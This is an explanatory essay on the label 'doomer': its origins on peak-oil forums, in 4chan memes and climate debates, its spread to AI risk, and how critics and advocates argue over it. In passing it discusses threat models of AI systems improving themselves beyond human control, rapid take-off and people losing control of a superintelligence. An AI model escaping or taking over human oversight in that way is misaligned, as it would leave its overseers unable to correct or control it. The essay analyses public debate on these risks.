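# "Doomer": why some AI risk advocates reject the label and others adopt it

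## What does "doomer" mean, and how did it come to be said of people who worry about AI?

"Doomer" is an informal name for a person who worries that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a catastrophe of similar size. People often use it as an insult. According to AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an entry in an online guide by specialists and volunteers, the insult comes from people "who take a dim view of such concerns". Some people called doomers reject the label, and others use it for themselves, jokingly or seriously. A neutral term for most of them is "AI risk advocate", meaning anyone who publicly argues that AI poses a risk of extinction or of permanent loss of human control.

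An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing such a catastrophe, although AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that people differ over what counts as doom. Reappropriation is when a group deliberately adopts a name that others use to insult it. Whether AI risk advocates could do that with "doomer" depends partly on the word's history, because it had users and opponents well before it was applied to AI.

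### Peak oil, a cartoon and the climate

Barry Popik, a collector of word histories, found his earliest example of the noun "doomer" in a post from 23 February 2005 on a message board about peak oil, the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum and starts to fall. The poster proposed, "just for a bit of fun", to sort the board's best-known members by outlook. An optimist expected peak oil to have no effects, a moderate expected serious effects that people would survive, and a doomer thought it was "all over for the human race". Popik believes the word was very rare before then. The one older quotation he gives, which he dates to 1979, contains "zoom, doom, and gloom" but not the word "doomer".

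Members of the board soon called themselves doomers and argued over who deserved the name. In March 2005 a poster called bart denied that a fellow member was one. Doomers slink into their holes, bart wrote, whereas someone with a book and hundreds of posts was "a fighter, not a doomer", since nobody who thought all effort futile would go to so much trouble. In August another member started a thread on "being a happy doomer". On Popik's evidence, members were applying a contested name to themselves but hardly reappropriating it, because the joke seems to have begun inside the group. The hostile version came a little later, in September 2005, when a contributor to Urban Dictionary, a website of slang definitions, accused doomers of faith and groupthink and added, "I used to be a doomer, but then I remembered how to add."

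In January 2007 the peak-oil writer Richard Heinberg explained to outsiders that doomers saw no hope of preserving modern civilization in any recognizable form, while "techno-fixers" expected a painful but successful adjustment. Bull (2009), in *Meet The Doomers*, shared a Toronto Star feature about "the high priests of the doomer set" and their expectation of a future out of *Mad Max*. Within the peak-oil movement, the permaculture author Toby Hemenway wrote that many of his colleagues "chafe at the label of doomer", but conceded that "a lot of us do have an apocalyptic bent" (Hemenway 2010, *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism*, an essay with a copyright date of 2006). He had once suggested in print that the end of cheap oil might bring "merely" mass unemployment and hardship, and hundreds of readers wrote in to call him a naïve optimist.

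Even then, a doomer could give up on prevention and still act. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who called himself a doomer, was preparing for a collapse that he did not expect anyone to stop. On his website, he urged readers to eat lower on the food chain, modify their homes and think about not having children.

In September 2018, users of the anonymous message board 4chan created a character called Doomer, a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had stopped trying. He was one of several variants of Wojak, a crudely sketched bald man, that they drew to mock different groups and gave names modelled on "boomer". The character had no particular theory about oil or anything else, and "doomer" began to shift from describing a forecast to describing a mood. Playlists of slowed-down post-punk followed, and in January 2020 a "doomer girl" appeared, whom many women took from 4chan and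 used for their own purposes.

Climate politics revived the forecast of collapse. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in The New Yorker that people should stop pretending they could avert climatic catastrophe, and commentary on his essay introduced the word "doomer" to readers who had never seen an oil forum. Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, had already predicted a near-term breakdown of civilization in his paper *Deep Adaptation* and asked people to prepare for it. Readers had downloaded the paper more than half a million times by March 2020, and it became close to a manifesto for self-described climate doomers. In its climate words of the year, the environmental magazine Grist (2020) defined a doomer as "someone who is convinced the world is headed straight for all-out collapse" and summarized the doomer's attitude to prevention as "why even bother".

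Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent years attacking that attitude. In a talk covered in Harvard Gazette's *Forget ‘doomers.’ Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says* (2024), he criticized both the doomers' science and their effect on campaigners. Some doomers hold that the Arctic has already released enough methane to make extinction-level warming unavoidable, and compare this with the "Great Dying" of 250 million years ago. Mann answered that neither current research on that event nor present-day evidence supports them. He also said doomism "potentially leads us down a path of inaction" because it sidelines the people most likely to demand change. Polluters and oil states want those people sidelined, he said, so "bad actors" spread the message on purpose.

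Mann later widened the charge in a 2025 book with Peter Hotez, a specialist in tropical medicine. *Action on climate change faces new threat*, an extract from the book, argues that doomers also split the movement by turning on its scientists. Its main example is Eliot Jacobson, a self-avowed doomer with 75,000 followers on Twitter, who called Mann and his colleague Katharine Hayhoe "hopium addicts". Posts like that are decent evidence of a split, but they do little to show that doomers cause inaction. That would take some sign that campaigners had read the doomers and stopped campaigning.

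Mann and Hotez also use the term "soft doomism" for the views of well-known scientists such as Kevin Anderson and James Hansen, who think that emissions cuts alone will not prevent catastrophic warming. Hansen concludes that governments should consider geoengineering, deliberate interference with the climate to cool it. Mann and Hotez think this is reckless, but it is a demand for more action. So even in the climate debate, where giving up was central to the definition, people had begun to apply the word to some who had not given up.

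### The move to AI

It is hard to establish when "doomer" was first used about AI. The best candidate for 2022 is a comment in *Convince me that humanity isn't doomed by AGI*, a thread on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the argument about AI risk took shape. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work that people can.) The commenter writes of "the AI doomer side" and its complicated mixture of mathematics and "handwaving". The thread probably dates from the spring of 2022, but the comment may have been added later, so 2022 is likely but too uncertain to rely on.

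The evidence is much better for 2023. Techdirt, a technology policy blog, complained in *The AI Doomers' Playbook* that "AI Doomerism is becoming mainstream thanks to mass media". Its main example of recent scaremongering was a March 2023 New York Times essay by Yuval Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, which dates the piece to that spring. A May 2023 copy of Wikipedia's article *Doomer* already lists "runaway artificial intelligence" as a doomer worry, after overpopulation, peak oil, climate change, pollution and nuclear weapons. The Atlantic published "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy" on 2 June, and the blog post *The Social and Intellectual Context of AI Doomerism* (2023) followed on 6 June. The expression was therefore in print by the start of June and had apparently been familiar for some weeks. By January 2024, Wiktionary's usage note on "doomerism" gave the risk of an AI takeover as one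 of the word's main subjects, alongside climate change and the lack of positive social change.

How "doomer" came to be applied to people who worry about AI has to be inferred. The Wikipedia list suggests that the word already described pessimists about other global problems and was extended to include AI. AI risk advocates also talked of "doom" themselves, asked one another for a p(doom), and gave threads titles like the one on LessWrong, so sceptics could form the label by adding a suffix to a word the advocates already used.

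Unlike the posts on the oil forum, the early AI examples come from outsiders describing the worriers, mostly without sympathy, and they tend to refer to a social circle as much as to a belief. The blog post of 6 June recommends background reading to anyone unaware that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky are "no more than one degree of separation from one another". TechTarget, a publisher of technology news, later wrote that "AI doomerism" is used "often dismissively, sometimes as a self-descriptor". Peak-oil enthusiasts seem to have used the word jokingly about themselves before others used it to insult them. AI risk advocates probably met it first as an insult, which is why their later use of it can be called reappropriation.

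### Three positions under one name

People who call someone an AI doomer may have quite different beliefs in mind. AISafety.info distinguishes three.

The mildest position is that extinction by AI is plausible enough to deserve attention and to justify giving something up to prevent it. Many people hold this view. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence call to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists. So did the heads of the leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers, the security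 expert Bruce Schneier and, from the debate over climate doomers, the campaigner Bill McKibben.

The statement attracted this range of signers partly because it is short. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested one sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree to it, and the sentence contains no probability, date or policy. A signature shows only that the signer takes the risk seriously. It may show less for the company heads, who had more to gain than the professors and whom critics at the time suspected of seeking publicity or friendly regulation. Even without the executives, the list is long enough to be a problem for the broad sense of "doomer", which would cover a good part of a scientific field. Journalists sometimes use the word that broadly. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an introduction to a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review,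 includes Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the doomers, and calls them a "small but influential community".

A much smaller group believes that extinction is very likely and that people should fight it anyway. AISafety.info names Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group he co-founded. People in this camp often put p(doom) above 95 per cent, but they are still trying to prevent extinction. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) reported that Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, said in the summer of 2025 that he was much more focused on "awareness raising" than on research. He was about to publish a book with Yudkowsky called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is conditional, and they wrote the book in the hope that nobody will build the AI it warns about.

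The remaining position is fatalism, the belief that extinction is inevitable and effort is pointless. "Doomer" usually has this sense in climate debates, but AISafety.info calls the position uncommon among people who worry about AI. The guide aims to get people interested in AI safety, so its claim may be biased. The nearest thing to a counterexample is a 2022 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the problem of controlling AI systems, that survival was unattainable, and that his colleagues should work towards dying with slightly more dignity. Some readers were appalled. One said the post would make nobody happier or more productive, while another said it had finally persuaded them to start working on the problem. Yudkowsky sounded fatalistic in the post but still asked people to keep working, and three years later he was promoting a book to the general public.

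Judging by public conduct can miss fatalists, because people who have quietly despaired do not found campaigns and will always be scarce among advocates. The climate debate suggests that this is a small problem, since climate fatalists run forums, attack scientists and gather large followings. If the AI debate had a similar movement, some of its members should be well known by now. AISafety.info is well placed to know of them, but it names people who hold the other two positions and nobody who holds the fatalist one.

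Believing that catastrophe is likely is different from fatalism, though the two are easily confused because both sound like despair. Yudkowsky's camp holds that extinction is nearly certain if nobody acts to prevent it, whereas a fatalist holds that acting would make no difference. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction without action at 95% and thinks effort could reduce it by 5 percentage points, while another puts it at 10% and thinks effort could reduce it by 0.1 points. The first expects fifty times as much from effort and so has far more reason to campaign, yet would usually be called a doomer and the second a moderate. This is because the label is based only on a rough sense of how high someone thinks the risk is without action, not on how much they think effort could reduce it. According to AISafety.info, the word also causes confusion because it can mean someone gloomy about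 technology in general, whereas many AI doomers are hopeful about technological progress except in AI. Disagreement over the meaning later became one reason to avoid the word.

Mann's complaint about people who talk others out of acting therefore fits the AI debate badly, because the best-known AI doomers spend their time urging people to act. One of their opponents, former White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks, has blamed what he calls "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' poor opinion of AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April. He is accusing doomers of having persuaded the public, which people who had given up would not be trying to do.

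## How do critics use the word, and what does it do for their argument?

Sacks first accused the doomers of getting their forecast wrong, and later of turning the public against AI. Other critics liken warnings about AI to warnings about the climate, say that alarm serves as advertising for AI, or blame it for harming American industry. A critic could make any of these arguments without the word "doomer", and parts of them are sound. The word's main effect is to make evidence against one forecast or one company seem to count against everyone who worries about AI.

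### The forecast that failed

On 9 August 2025, days after OpenAI's release of GPT-5 met with disappointment, Sacks wrote on X, "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took its title from his description of the AI race as neither too hot nor too cold. The economist Tyler Cowen agreed with the post and reprinted it in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

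According to Sacks, the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work. Instead, he saw leading models with similar benchmark scores, companies that kept overtaking one another with each new version, and models developing separate strengths in areas such as coding and mathematics. He concluded that there was no take-off and that the doomers were wrong.

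His observations support the claim that no rapid take-off was under way in August 2025. They show that doomers were "wrong" only if doomers had predicted one by then, and he names nobody who did. Someone who expected a take-off in 2030 would have expected 2025 to look much as he describes it. He also concedes that "this could change".

How much an uneventful summer should change someone's mind depends on what they expected. Suppose one person had put the chance of a take-off by August 2025 at 20%, of a later one at 50%, and of none at all at 30%. Once August passes without a take-off, the two remaining probabilities are rescaled to total 100%, and the chance of a take-off ever happening falls from 70% to 62.5%. If a second person had put 90% on a take-off by August, 5% on a later one and 5% on none, their chance falls from 95% to 50%. Sacks has a serious argument against the second person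 and a minor one against the first, but he calls them both doomers. Cowen's comment was more careful. He was pleased with GPT-5 and thought it was evidence against the extreme scenarios, "whether destructive or utopian".

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, was also more precise about his target, calling the "notion of imminent AGI" "effectively proven wrong". One disappointing product isn't enough to prove that, but the claim he attacked was at least about dates. MIT Technology Review interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, published in December 2025. One of them, Stuart Russell, replied that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Most of those interviewed said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher, was relieved ("Thank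 God we have more time"). Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of a forecast called *AI 2027*, described the two officials' posts as "deranged and/or dishonest".

Russell is right that a danger can be real without being close. But what governments should do depends a good deal on the timing, and a halt to AI development is easier to defend if the danger is three years away than if it is thirty. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the magazine that if AGI were possible within even 30 years, many people should be working on the problem. That is a good argument for research and preparation but a weaker one for an immediate ban. Advocates who campaigned on very short timelines should correct what they told their audience when those timelines slip.

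Sacks's post also makes a better argument, which does not depend on dates. Quoting the investor Balaji Srinivasan, he expects many models of similar ability to produce a balance of power instead of "a single dominant AGI". This should reassure anyone who mainly fears one runaway system. It is less reassuring if no company can control its own system, since several uncontrolled systems could balance one another and still leave people with no say. Sacks thinks the most likely dystopia combines corporate and state power, with "Orwellian" results. He does not call that a doomer narrative, and uses "doomer" for people who fear what he considers the wrong catastrophe.

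### The comparison with climate warnings

In June 2026, The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* called AI doomerism "the climate template, reproduced almost line for line". It argued that climate alarmists spent decades giving confident dates for an ice-free Arctic, drowned cities and hundreds of millions of refugees, and kept demanding government control after those dates passed. Many of the same people, it said, have now moved on to AI. McKibben, whose 1989 book *The End of Nature* the newsletter treats as a founding text of climate alarm, signed the 2023 statement on extinction and said the neglect of early climate warnings was a reason to think AI through. Harari and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists have also warned about both climate change and AI. In January, the Bulletin set its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever.

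A forecaster's failed predictions are a fair reason to discount their warnings about AI, but The Dossier quotes none by McKibben, Harari or the Bulletin. It attributes the missed dates only to "alarmists". Even if McKibben had a terrible record, that would be no reason to discount Hinton or Bengio, who signed the same sentence after careers spent building AI.

Most of the newsletter's evidence is about jobs. Its main target is Senator Bernie Sanders, whose committee staff warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. It cites two sources against him: the Yale Budget Lab, which found mostly "stability" in the labour market, and Anthropic research that found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. This is decent evidence that AI has not already put millions out of work, but it is weaker evidence against a ten-year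 forecast and irrelevant to whether people could lose control of a superintelligence. Because "doomerism" covers both worries, a reader can wrongly conclude that employment figures have refuted the one about superintelligence.

The Dossier's best point is that the prophecy is "unfalsifiable". Advocates can cite layoffs as proof of the danger, and if none come, they can say that the alarm came just in time or that the catastrophe is late. This objection is harder to answer for extinction than for jobs, since nobody would be left to record the result, and a year of survival is compatible with a fairly high risk. Advocates can answer it only by saying in advance what they expect to see along the way, and by when. Sacks offered one such test when he asked whether a single model was pulling ahead, and he thought the doomers' claim had failed it. His criticism and The Dossier's cannot both be true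 of the same claim, because a claim that has failed a test is falsifiable.

The climate comparison also changes who counts as a doomer. The climate doomers Mann criticized thought action was futile. The Dossier uses the word for politicians who want a robot tax and a moratorium on data centres, and faults them for wanting far too much action. Its headline also calls them "prophets", which is close to the charge that the movement is a cult.

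### Alarm as advertising

Some critics object to the alarm because they think it has helped AI companies. In March 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who wanted to slow AI down had sped it up by announcing that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would transform the world very soon. In his view, these claims gave the companies free publicity, helped make them rich on a promise they had not kept, and helped persuade the White House that the technology was vital to national survival.

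Marcus's example is a dispute over military AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and for drones with no human in the loop. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, dismissed his objections and signed a contract with OpenAI that Marcus considers "loophole-laden". Marcus borrows part of this argument from the writer Casey Mock, who thinks the doomers' claims "whet Hegseth's appetite". In Mock's view, they never considered what impulsive or ill-intentioned officials would do with a technology they had heard was "the hinge of history".

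The first part of this is plausible, since anyone who announces that a product will soon outthink humanity is also telling investors that it is valuable. The link to Hegseth is much weaker, and Marcus says only that the hype was "perhaps in part" to blame. He offers no evidence that Hegseth was listening to independent advocates rather than to the companies, which had an incentive to promote their own products. His case that the forecasts were absurd also relies on a list of failings he drew up in the summer of 2025, such as illegal chess moves and miscounted letters, which describes only the models available then.

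Marcus's title usefully limits the charge to doomers who say that "AGI is nigh", but later in the essay he drops that limit and blames "the doomer campaign". An advocate who thinks AGI may be 20 years away has not oversold anything, and Marcus is in roughly that position himself. He says he is not a doomer, but he wants society to work much harder on AI safety and thinks that even 10 to 20 years is "not a lot". He might well qualify as a doomer under the mildest definition that AISafety.info gives.

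Cal Newport, a computer scientist, directs a similar complaint at the companies. His *Dear AI Companies* (June 2026) summarizes an essay he wrote for The New York Times against what he calls "doom trolling". He had lost patience over *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic report on how AI systems might improve themselves beyond human control. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist.

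Newport argues that the companies are behaving badly whether or not they believe their products might cause widespread harm. If they believe it, they must stop at once and do everything they can to stop their competitors. If they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

A company could reply that it believes in the danger, expects others to build the technology anyway, and thinks it can make the outcome safer by staying in front. This reply has some force because a rival's uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everybody. Newport's Ford example makes the reply sound ridiculous, but it leaves out this shared danger, since a rival's faulty truck does not set fire to a Ford. The reply is still suspiciously convenient, since every company in the race can give it, and Newport is right to ask for more than a warning from people who profit by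 ignoring it. His remedy is less convincing, because he wants AI companies to behave like ordinary consumer businesses and affirm that they do not intend to cause existential damage, when the fear is mostly of damage that nobody intends. One of his readers compared the AI companies with fossil-fuel companies in the 1970s, which knew of grave risks and hid them, and if AI companies have similar knowledge, staying silent about it would be worse than trolling.

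Little of this applies to advocates outside the companies. Yudkowsky and Soares don't sell a chatbot, and they would gladly accept Newport's first alternative, since they are calling for a stop. Calling the warnings "trolling" also assumes that they are insincere, which is only one half of the dilemma.

### Investment, China and campaign money

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in the No Priors podcast episode *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models* (8 January 2026) that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative". In the passage that PC Gamer quotes, he argues that when 90% of the messaging is about the end of the world, people become too frightened to make the investments that would make AI safer and more useful, which implies that doomers are making AI more dangerous.

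Huang gave no source for the 90%. His account of investment is also nearly the opposite of Marcus's, since Marcus thinks the alarm helped make AI companies wealthy. The sums involved fit Marcus's account better, at least on whether investment rose or fell. Frank Landymore, in *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*, attributed Nvidia's value of nearly $5 trillion to demand for its chips. Fear may still have discouraged investment in safety in particular, but Huang offered no evidence for that.

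Huang was more plausible when he said that doomer messages lead to policy, and that policy may affect the industry. Regulation does have costs, and a small company may find them harder to bear than a large one. He asked why well-known figures were urging governments to adopt rules that would "suffocate startups". When one of the hosts suggested that they wanted to shut out competitors, he said he did not know. Nvidia would lose sales if governments slowed AI down, which is a reason to check his claims but not to dismiss them. He also conceded that doomers say "a lot of very sensible things", but gave no example. By May, according to Ma (2026), he was saying that people who warn of an AI apocalypse mean to help but that their predictions will backfire. In October, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) cast him as the chief opponent of "AI doomerism".

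In Washington, critics most often warn that doomerism will make America lose to China. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a group that campaigns against "AI doomerism", told the New York Post that the main consequence of doomerism would be that "America will fall behind in the global AI race". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the interview. Advocates of a halt do have to explain how it would bind China, because if only American companies slow down, others may build the same systems with less care. Some advocates have called for international "red lines" for that reason. Calling them doomers lets a critic skip the question of whether such an agreement could work.

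The word can also cover people with no opinion about superintelligence. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* counts local opposition to data centres among the doomers' successes, and cites an estimate that such opposition has blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects in two years. People can object to a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without believing that AI will kill anyone.

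The same thing happens with money. In November 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that Sacks blames public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he puts at about $1 billion. A later report, Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, counted $5.9 billion spent and another $37.8 billion pledged. Its summary attributes the money to "Effective Altruist megadonors" and people connected with Anthropic, and says the money supports left-of-center causes as well as AI regulation. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.) The New York Post's version said "doomers" had been "spending a fortune". A reader could easily assume that the whole sum was for warnings about AI.

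Sacks is right that there is an organized, well-funded campaign to persuade the public about AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had funded 30 projects to make AI safety content and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The British group ControlAI paid for a YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views, when all the videos on its own channel had drawn about 8,000. But the Seismic Foundation, which itself works on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. If the campaign had created the public's distrust of AI, existential risk would probably rank higher.

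Super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, have called the AI safety community "doomers" and accused it of promoting rules that favour Anthropic. The suspicion has some basis, because the movement's most influential donors invested early in Anthropic. One of these committees, Leading the Future, had raised over $100 million and entered nearly 30 races by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who wanted stronger AI safety rules, lost his primary that month.

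The word itself probably doesn't win many votes. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Ads like these appeal to party loyalty, and "doomer" may be more useful with officials and journalists, who already know what it means.

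The most serious accusation concerns violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Advocates should take seriously the possibility that talk of extinction will move an unstable reader to violence. But using the word "doomers" extends the blame from particular statements to everyone who shares the worry, including people who have only ever asked for legislation. In *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, the Tech Oversight Project cited work by the journalist Taylor Lorenz and accused the super PAC Leading the Future of paying for fake accounts that posed as its opponents and called for violence. Supporters of Bores said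 one such account used the name "Jonathan Doomer". The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the big technology companies, so its claim remains an allegation.

### The word in news reports

Journalists also use "doomer" without meaning to attack anyone. The subtitle of *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, in The Atlantic, called the industry's apocalyptic voices "more panicked" but also "harder to dismiss". In January 2026, Fortune described the "so-called AI doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will "eventually" be a net negative for humanity. That definition includes many people who do not expect extinction, and nothing that happened in August 2025 could refute it.

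The MIT Technology Review feature is a good example of the neutral use because it relies on the word so heavily. It opens, "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer". It uses the word to distinguish one camp in a policy dispute from accelerationists, who want AI developed faster and with few restrictions, and from "AI ethics" researchers, who favour regulation as doomers do but tend to regard AGI as science fiction or a scam. A short, familiar name is convenient for that purpose, and the feature gives the people it calls doomers plenty of room to explain themselves.

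Even so, the name fits some of them badly. The feature introduces Hinton as a Nobel laureate "who's not sure what's coming", an odd way to describe a doomer. It also says near the start that many of its subjects would be more likely to describe themselves as "advocates for AI safety than as literal ...". But its joke about whether they are "quietly adjusting their timelines for the apocalypse" would not work with a plainer name.

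## Why do many AI risk advocates refuse the word?

Some AI risk advocates object to "doomer" because they think the word makes everyone argue worse, whoever the target is, which is a reason to avoid it altogether. Others object only because they think it doesn't describe them, so they can still use it about other people, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic has done.

### A belief or an identity

In an online discussion among AI risk advocates, one complaint was that the word damages argument. The complaint draws on *Keep Your Identity Small*, an essay by the programmer and investor Paul Graham. Graham noticed that arguments about politics and religion rarely get anywhere, and he thought this was because people treat their views on these subjects as part of who they are. He advised letting as few things as possible into one's identity.

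"Given the evidence I have seen, I think extinction is likely" expresses a belief that new evidence can change, while "I am a doomer" sounds more like a statement of membership. The advocate who opened the discussion worried that once people describe themselves or one another that way, changing a probability starts to mean leaving a group. People dislike being the odd one out among their friends, so the pressure affects both doomers and people whose friends all think doomers are cranks. He admitted that he had added to it himself by showing surprise, in a way that pushed people to conform, when their p(doom) was not what he expected.

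He also thought the word sorted people into tribes. Friends tend to hold similar beliefs, so pessimists and optimists about AI already form separate social circles, and a name makes it easier to treat those circles as opposing sides. People then discuss each other instead of AI, and they can dismiss a person much more easily than an argument.

One reply was that every name for a group simplifies its members. He answered that "rationalist" and "effective altruist" are names people chose for a broad outlook that they seldom change, whereas a forecast about AI should change whenever the evidence does. That is a good answer if "doomer" refers only to a forecast, but some people use it more broadly. One defender of the word used it for a cluster of three beliefs: that p(doom) is high, that AI will have little effect on the world before it becomes very dangerous, and that the most powerful models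 will behave as highly rational agents. Together these are closer to a school of thought, which usually does get a name.

Someone else argued that social media produces tribes whatever words people use, so avoiding "doomer" would make almost no difference. Social media is probably the larger cause, but the argument is less persuasive about colleagues who use the word in person, as some did.

The label doesn't completely stop people from changing their minds, since most of the doomers MIT Technology Review interviewed had pushed back their AI timelines. But a small change like that is easy because it doesn't require leaving the group. It would be harder for a well-known doomer to lower their estimated risk of catastrophe from 90% to 5% and tell their friends.

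The same advocate considered whether reappropriation would solve the problem. "Rats" may have started as a mocking name for rationalists, or just as an abbreviation, and it now seems to carry little hostility. "Doomer" could change in the same way. He thought this would still leave people with an identity where they ought to have a revisable belief. Even if the word stopped being hurtful, it could still make it hard for people to change their minds. It might even make it harder, since someone who proudly adopts an insult has publicly taken a side. Experiments on whether reclaiming an insult makes it less hurtful therefore can't answer this objection. The objection also applies more strongly to calling oneself a doomer than to being called one, because people who never accepted the label don't have to renounce it if they change their minds.

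### Hostile and friendly uses

Another complaint was that outsiders had imposed the word, often as an insult. It resembles "boomer", which many people know best from "OK boomer", a phrase younger people use to dismiss older ones. In most other settings, it would seem hostile to call people by a name they did not choose and mostly have not adopted.

Some AI safety insiders used "doomer" themselves. The word was common at Constellation, a workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, and at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of their research. Many people there wanted a short name for a real cluster of views and didn't mean it as a slur.

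This shows that a person who says "doomer" may mean no harm, but not that the word is harmless in public. Colleagues in Berkeley know one another and can hear the tone, but a stranger reading the word in one of David Sacks's posts can't assume that it is friendly. The researchers who used it in a friendly way also seem to have applied it mostly to people who worried about AI more than they did, so their use is weak evidence that those people had accepted the label.

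One participant doubted that anyone called themselves a doomer. Another replied that some people did, either to save space on Twitter or to reclaim the word, usually after somebody had used it to demean them. The Blaze's *The doomer delusion* (2026) describes the doomer identity as one that adherents "proudly reclaim" from their critics. The column is hostile, and its author has a reason to exaggerate, since people who accept a name are easier to blame for whatever it suggests. Still, if more people now call themselves doomers, it is harder to complain that only outsiders use the word.

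The best practical defence of the word came from someone who disagreed with the doomers. Advocates were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a significant political programme, so other people were bound to discuss them and needed a name for them. "AI safety" had once been suitable, but Yudkowsky now rejected it because it had come to cover much else, and few people had adopted his replacement. That left critics to choose between an inaccurate term, "AI safety", and a rude one, "doomer". This critic chose "doomer" and promised to switch as soon as the advocates agreed on a name.

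That's a reasonable excuse for using the word now and then. But a loose movement has no way to vote on its name, so agreement may never come, and "people who think AI could cause human extinction" was available all along. The phrase is awkward in a headline, but a critic who wants to answer these people's arguments has room for it. The advocate who began the discussion thought its length might be an advantage, because it slightly discourages talking about people when one could be talking about their arguments.

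### Five per cent or eighty

When the same advocate began writing against the word, he assumed that a doomer was someone with a p(doom) of about 80% or more. He then asked a few people at a party what it meant. One definition covered anyone who thinks AI is a big problem worth worrying about, even with a p(doom) as low as 5%. Another referred to a particular circle of researchers around MIRI, such as Yudkowsky, Soares and Evan Hubinger.

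A few guests at one party are too few to represent AI risk advocates in general. But if they were his friends and colleagues, they probably talked about AI risk often, and one would expect them to agree on the word if anybody did.

The definitions pick out different people. Someone who puts extinction at 10% is a doomer by the loosest definition but falls far short of the 80% definition. A researcher from the MIRI circle who came down to 50% would still be a doomer by association, but not by the 80% definition. This confuses policy arguments. If a speaker says "doomers want to ban AI" and means MIRI, a listener who uses the loosest definition will conclude that everyone who is worried wants a ban, including people who would be content with mandatory testing.

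"Doomer" is easier to replace than "liberal" or "conservative," which defenders of the word can point out are also vague. No single number measures how liberal a person is, but a speaker who means "people who put the chance of extinction above 80%" can say so. That phrase isn't exact either, because people differ over what counts as doom, but it prevents far more misunderstandings than "doomer" does.

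In October 2024, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, discussed on X how relevant the term is. It fits Legg awkwardly because he signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which makes him a doomer by the loosest definition, but has spent his career trying to build AGI.

### Dismissal and silence

One participant in the advocates' discussion thought politeness was irrelevant. This person argued that the word is meant to reduce an entire argument to something people can easily ignore, and that anyone who says "doomer" should be treated as unserious. But that response also dismisses people over one word without asking what they meant, and it would have dismissed many AI safety researchers in Berkeley who used the word themselves.

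AI sceptics make the same complaint about the label "denialist". Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) argues that the word mainly helps the person who uses it, who can "point, declare victory, and move on" without engaging with anyone's views. Some advocates have reportedly called their opponents "AI risk deniers". If anything, "denier" is more unfair than "doomer". "Doomer" implies that someone is too gloomy, which may or may not be true, whereas "denier" implies that the danger is established and only a stubborn person would question it. Advocates who want their critics to give up "doomer" should also give up "denier".

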